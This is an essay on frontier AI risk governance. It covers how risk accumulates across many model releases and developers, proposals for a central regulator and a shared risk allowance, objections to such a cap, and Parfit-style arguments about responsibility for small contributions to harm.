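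Only an assessment of all developers' models can detect increases in risk that come from several companies at once. But it requires information that no company has about its rivals' tests, safeguards, users and unreleased systems. A national regulator could collect this information from the companies under its authority, and an international body could in principle collect it from the others.

### The twelve releases under each unit

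In the earlier example, twelve releases each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Suppose one developer makes a release every two months. The table shows when the series first exceeds a limit on each unit. In the last row, four developers each release at this rate.

| Unit of assessment | Limit | First release to break it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.5 points per release | none | never |
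| Chain from a fixed anchor | 3 points above the anchor | eighth | month 16 |
| One developer's models over a period | 1 point per half-year | third | month 6 |
| All developers' models | 3 points in total | eighth overall, each developer's second | month 4 |

The developer breaks the half-yearly limit in the first half-year, because its three releases add 1.2 points. If it made only two releases per half-year, it would add 0.8 points in each and comply, but the total would still pass 3 points at the eighth release, after two years instead of 16 months. A limit for each period, like a rate limit on capability, slows accumulation but does not stop it.

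The other limits have gaps too. If the developer split the twelve releases equally between two product lines with separate anchors, each line would add 2.4 points and stay within its allowance of 3, but the total would rise by 4.8. Four developers that each kept to their own limit of two releases per half-year would together add 3.2 points in six months, which exceeds the shared limit.

A shared allowance makes it hard to decide which company should have to stop. Each of the four companies has added 0.8 points of risk in four months, and the one that makes the eighth release merely released its second model after the others.

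### What a central coordinator would need to see

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares AI oversight today with banking regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators checked each bank separately, which did not protect the system from risks that many banks shared. The Basel III international standards later added system-wide rules, including extra capital requirements for the most important banks and for periods when credit grows quickly.

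Mehta proposes a government coordinator that would collect reports from frontier developers, starting with the systems they use internally. The coordinator would look for connections between companies, such as similar model designs, overlapping training data, and shared cloud providers or software tools. It would receive a warning if the same trick got past the safeguards of two companies in one reporting period, or if several companies crossed a dangerous capability threshold at about the same time. A company looking only at its own models could mistake either event for an isolated problem.

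To compare systems, Mehta multiplies a model's effective training compute by a score for its autonomy and a score for its reach, each between 0 and 1. An autonomy score of 1 means the model matches the most autonomous system so far, and a reach score of 1 means it matches the most widely deployed model. Mehta considers it an advantage that this scale moves with the industry.

Scoring models relative to current systems makes accumulated risk harder to detect. Suppose a model has an effective compute of 100, an autonomy score of 1 and a reach score of 0.5, which multiply to 50. A year later, a new system is twice as autonomous. The old model's autonomy score drops to 0.5 and its result to 25, although it can still do everything it could before. Adding up these results across the industry would hide much of the growth in autonomy. A coordinator could avoid this by scoring every model against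 the systems of one fixed year and letting scores rise above 1.

Mehta would also tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry rise unusually fast and relax them when progress slows. The argument for relaxing them is partly political, since rules that can loosen may be more likely to survive a change of government. But if progress stopped for a year, the requirements could loosen while total risk was at its highest so far, so the coordinator would need to track the level of risk as well as its growth.

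No US agency has the authority to do all this. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and that CAISI evaluate them, but neither can yet require reports or enforce a response. The scheme would therefore start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta acknowledges that nobody yet measures the connections between AI companies, and that banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between banks.

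### Dividing a shared allowance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not each company, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also says regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, but does not explain how to divide a limit among companies.

Aviation mostly avoids that question because its limit applies to each flight-hour, so a new airline doesn't need a share of anyone else's allowance. The disadvantage, as with the European GAMAB rule, is that the total risk grows with use.

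*CENTRY* (2026), a method for continuously estimating the risk from AI systems, includes a risk budget, but for the parts of a single system. An organisation sets a maximum risk for its data, its hardware and its models, and the three maximums add up to the total budget. With developers in place of components, the rule would be

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N ≤ B,

where each r is the risk from one developer's models and B is the total allowance. One organisation can decide for itself how to divide the budget among its components, but competing developers need somebody else to decide or a rule they all accept.

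Suppose B is 3 points above today's risk and there are four developers. Equal shares would give each developer 0.75 points, enough for one release that adds 0.4 points but not two. Together they could make four releases, although the full 3 points would allow seven. A fifth developer would reduce everyone's share to 0.6 points, and an existing company could try to get a second share by splitting in two.

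Under a first-come, first-served rule, the first seven releases would go ahead, whoever made them. This rule is simple to run, but it rewards haste, because a company that spent another month on testing might find the allowance used up.

Trading would let companies buy and sell parts of the allowance. A developer that lowered its own risk with better filters could sell the points it no longer needed, so it would have a commercial reason to improve its safeguards. Carbon markets work the same way, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the risk from one model may overlap with the risk from another, or the two models may be more dangerous together. A rich company could also buy up the allowance to keep its rivals out.

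A regulator that decided case by case could take such overlaps into account and reserve room for models that mostly help defenders. It would need a lot of expertise, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby it. Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish developers that had fallen out of favour. Mehta suggests protections including strict limits on how officials may use the data, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

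The way a company releases a model should also affect how much of the allowance it uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a model's expected harm by 1 if the public can use it through an online service, by less if access is restricted, and by a factor that can be higher than 1 if the weights are open. A developer that withdrew a closed model could get its points back, while an open-weight model would keep using its points until defences improved. This would accurately reflect the permanence of open release, but it could use so many points that open release becomes impractical.

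Somebody would also have to decide how to treat reductions in risk that come from outside the industry. If a new system for screening DNA orders cut the yearly risk by 1.2 points, a regulator could let whoever paid for the screening, or all developers, add that much risk. It could instead lower the allowance by 1.2 points. Only this last option would leave the public safer once developers had used up the remaining allowance.

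### Objections to a shared limit

Applying a limit of 3 points requires measuring tenths of a point, and current estimates are much too coarse for that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This tenfold range does not include the uncertainty in estimating how much damage AI adds.

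In the same study, researchers calculate that a developer would have to reduce exposure to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview to roughly 1.5% of the level under full public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. But this figure scales with the estimate of total damage, and the range of that estimate alone would put it anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion. The other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

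In the twelve-release example, suppose the true risk of each release could be anywhere from one-third to three times the estimate of 0.4 points. An allowance of 3 points would then cover as few as two releases or as many as 22. This uncertainty is a strong argument against dividing fractions of a point among companies, at least for now.

A regulator could set a crude limit shared across companies without estimating the risk of each model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum standard for cyberattacks, under which a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Every company would test its models with the same computing budget and number of attempts. No model completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A regulator could go further and limit how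 many such models were available to the general public at once. That rule would be blunt, but outsiders could check it. Outsiders can already partly check the proposed standard, though nobody has the power to enforce it across companies.

Developers would also have a reason to understate their risk. Mehta points out that banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own calculations. Basel rules now require a bank to count at least 72.5% of the risk calculated by a standard method. If an AI regulator calculated a release's risk as 0.4 points and the developer calculated it as 0.2, a similar rule would make the developer count at least 0.29.

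A shared cap could favour early entrants. In the example, four existing developers use up nearly all of the cap within four months, and a safer company that enters in the fifth month can release nothing until someone else reduces risk. A regulator could reserve part of the cap for newcomers or make each share expire after a few years. Expiry works for closed models, which a company can withdraw, but not for open weights.

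Reckless states are harder to deal with. Suppose developers in a country outside the scheme add 3 points of risk. If the regulator counts those points, its own developers may not be allowed to release anything, although they did not cause the problem. If it ignores them, its limit no longer covers the total risk. Only an agreement with the other country would solve this. Mehta thinks that shared minimum rules in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would discourage many companies from moving to places with weaker rules, but a government determined to race would still be outside them.

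A cap on risk alone also leaves out benefits, which accumulate too. Suppose that each release adds 0.4 points of yearly risk, that this is as bad as losing $4 billion a year, and that each release brings $5 billion in benefits. All twelve releases would then bring $60 billion in benefits for $48 billion in expected harm. A cap of 3 points would block the eighth release even though it was just as worthwhile as the first.

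This could be a good reason to set a higher limit, but developers have to count benefits in the same way as risks. If most users of the twelfth model would otherwise have used the eleventh, the new model's benefit is only the improvement, perhaps $1 billion. A company that counts all of a model's benefits, but only the risk it adds beyond that of existing models, will approve almost anything. The people who benefit may also not be the ones at risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes, great uncertainty and harms that are hard to price.

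### Responsibility for small contributions

Developers and their critics disagree about measurement, and also about whether a developer is responsible only for the difference it makes or for its part in what all developers do together. The philosopher Derek Parfit found some truth in both views in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Parfit begins by rejecting the idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of a joint result. Suppose four people are about to rescue a hundred trapped miners and don't need help. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth person took credit for an equal share of twenty miners, they would join the rescue and ten people would die needlessly. They should instead ask how many more people would be saved if they joined, which is none. Dividing the total risk from AI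 by the number of developers is similarly misleading, because it doesn't show how much each developer changes that risk.

But the difference one person makes can't be the only thing that matters. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter changes the outcome, given what the other does, yet both plainly act wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

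Williams and colleagues give an industrial example of the same problem. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mining companies protects the worker. Each can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold all five companies liable.

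The asbestos example illustrates what happens when several available models can each help with the same attack, and each developer can point to the others and claim a marginal risk of nearly zero. Williams and colleagues suggest that such liability could apply to AI when several models contribute to harming one person, for example by producing sexual images without consent. A company might be especially exposed to liability if it had recognised a danger and introduced safeguards, then weakened them because a rival had none, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

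Any four of the five mines, but no fewer, could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, so it is difficult to say exactly which group caused the harm. Parfit normally limits responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented a harm if all its members had acted differently, so as not to blame bystanders. He acknowledges that cases with several such groups need a further principle. A regulator would face a similar question if the shared allowance ran out and stopping any one of four developers would be enough to stay within it.

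*Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) quotes Parfit's best-known case about contributions too small to notice. Each of a thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on a different victim. Now each presses a button that slightly increases the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

The torturers resemble developers whose separate releases each add less risk than an evaluation can detect. The torturers could argue that an act is permissible if nobody can notice its effect. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) rebuts this defence by comparing two lotteries. The first picks a pain level at random from 0 to 999. The second gives a level from 1 to 1,000, always one step higher than the first would have given.

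If no single step makes the victim worse off, switching to the higher lottery can't make the victim worse off either, whatever the draw. But the two lotteries give the same chance of every pain level from 1 to 999, and differ only in that the higher one replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain with an equal chance of the worst pain. The higher lottery is therefore clearly worse for the victim. So it can't be true both that no step makes the victim worse off and that an act guaranteed not to make anyone worse off is always permissible.

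Elga's argument does not identify the harmful steps, and it does not cover cases where an act has only a small chance of making a difference. Parfit addresses such cases by imagining nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers should expect about one catastrophe every ten days.

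An AI release is more like one of the reactor parts than one of the torturers' buttons, because it adds a small chance of harm rather than an imperceptible amount of pain. Parfit observes that a very small chance is still a chance, whereas one can argue that pain nobody notices isn't pain. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a release that adds 0.4 percentage points to its yearly probability adds 4,000 expected deaths a year, whether or not a test can detect the increase. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use, deals with imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's account does.

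The torturers and the mines involve many parties, but one person can also end up worse off through small steps. Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone wearing a device that causes pain at settings up to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one setting, but he may never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. As White (2017) explains, by the top setting he would gladly return all $10 million to switch the device off. His preferences are intransitive because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last.

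Quinn's case applies to a single developer that compares each model with its previous one, gains something from every release and can't undo earlier releases. The inability to undo a release fits open weights best. Quinn lets the man try out different settings at the start of each week, so he can learn how bad the high settings are before he reaches them. A developer can similarly run old and new models on the same tests, but it can't test in advance what a society full of its future models would be like.

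*Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) replies that some of the individual steps must not be worth taking. If a hundred equal increases in pain are not worth the money paid for all of them, then the average increase is not worth the payment for it. Likewise, if the combined benefits of the twelve releases don't justify 4.8 points of risk, at least one release didn't justify its own 0.4 points, even though it passed. Whoever approved it overestimated its benefits, underestimated its risk or never compared the two.

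Unlike an AI developer, the self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, so he at least has a reason to add them up. A developer gets the revenue from a release, while most of the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Parfit also describes cases in which everyone does the best they can, given what the others do, and the result is still worse than it could have been. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and the best outcome is that both slow down, while the worst is that only one does. A company may then be right to race because its rival is racing, but the two together act wrongly if they could have agreed to slow down. Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause has this form.

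A company can have a good reason to release a model today and still be partly responsible for the lack of a joint limit. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each has real influence over whether they agree on a limit or governments impose one. A company that defends its releases by pointing to its rivals has little excuse for opposing rules that would bind them all.
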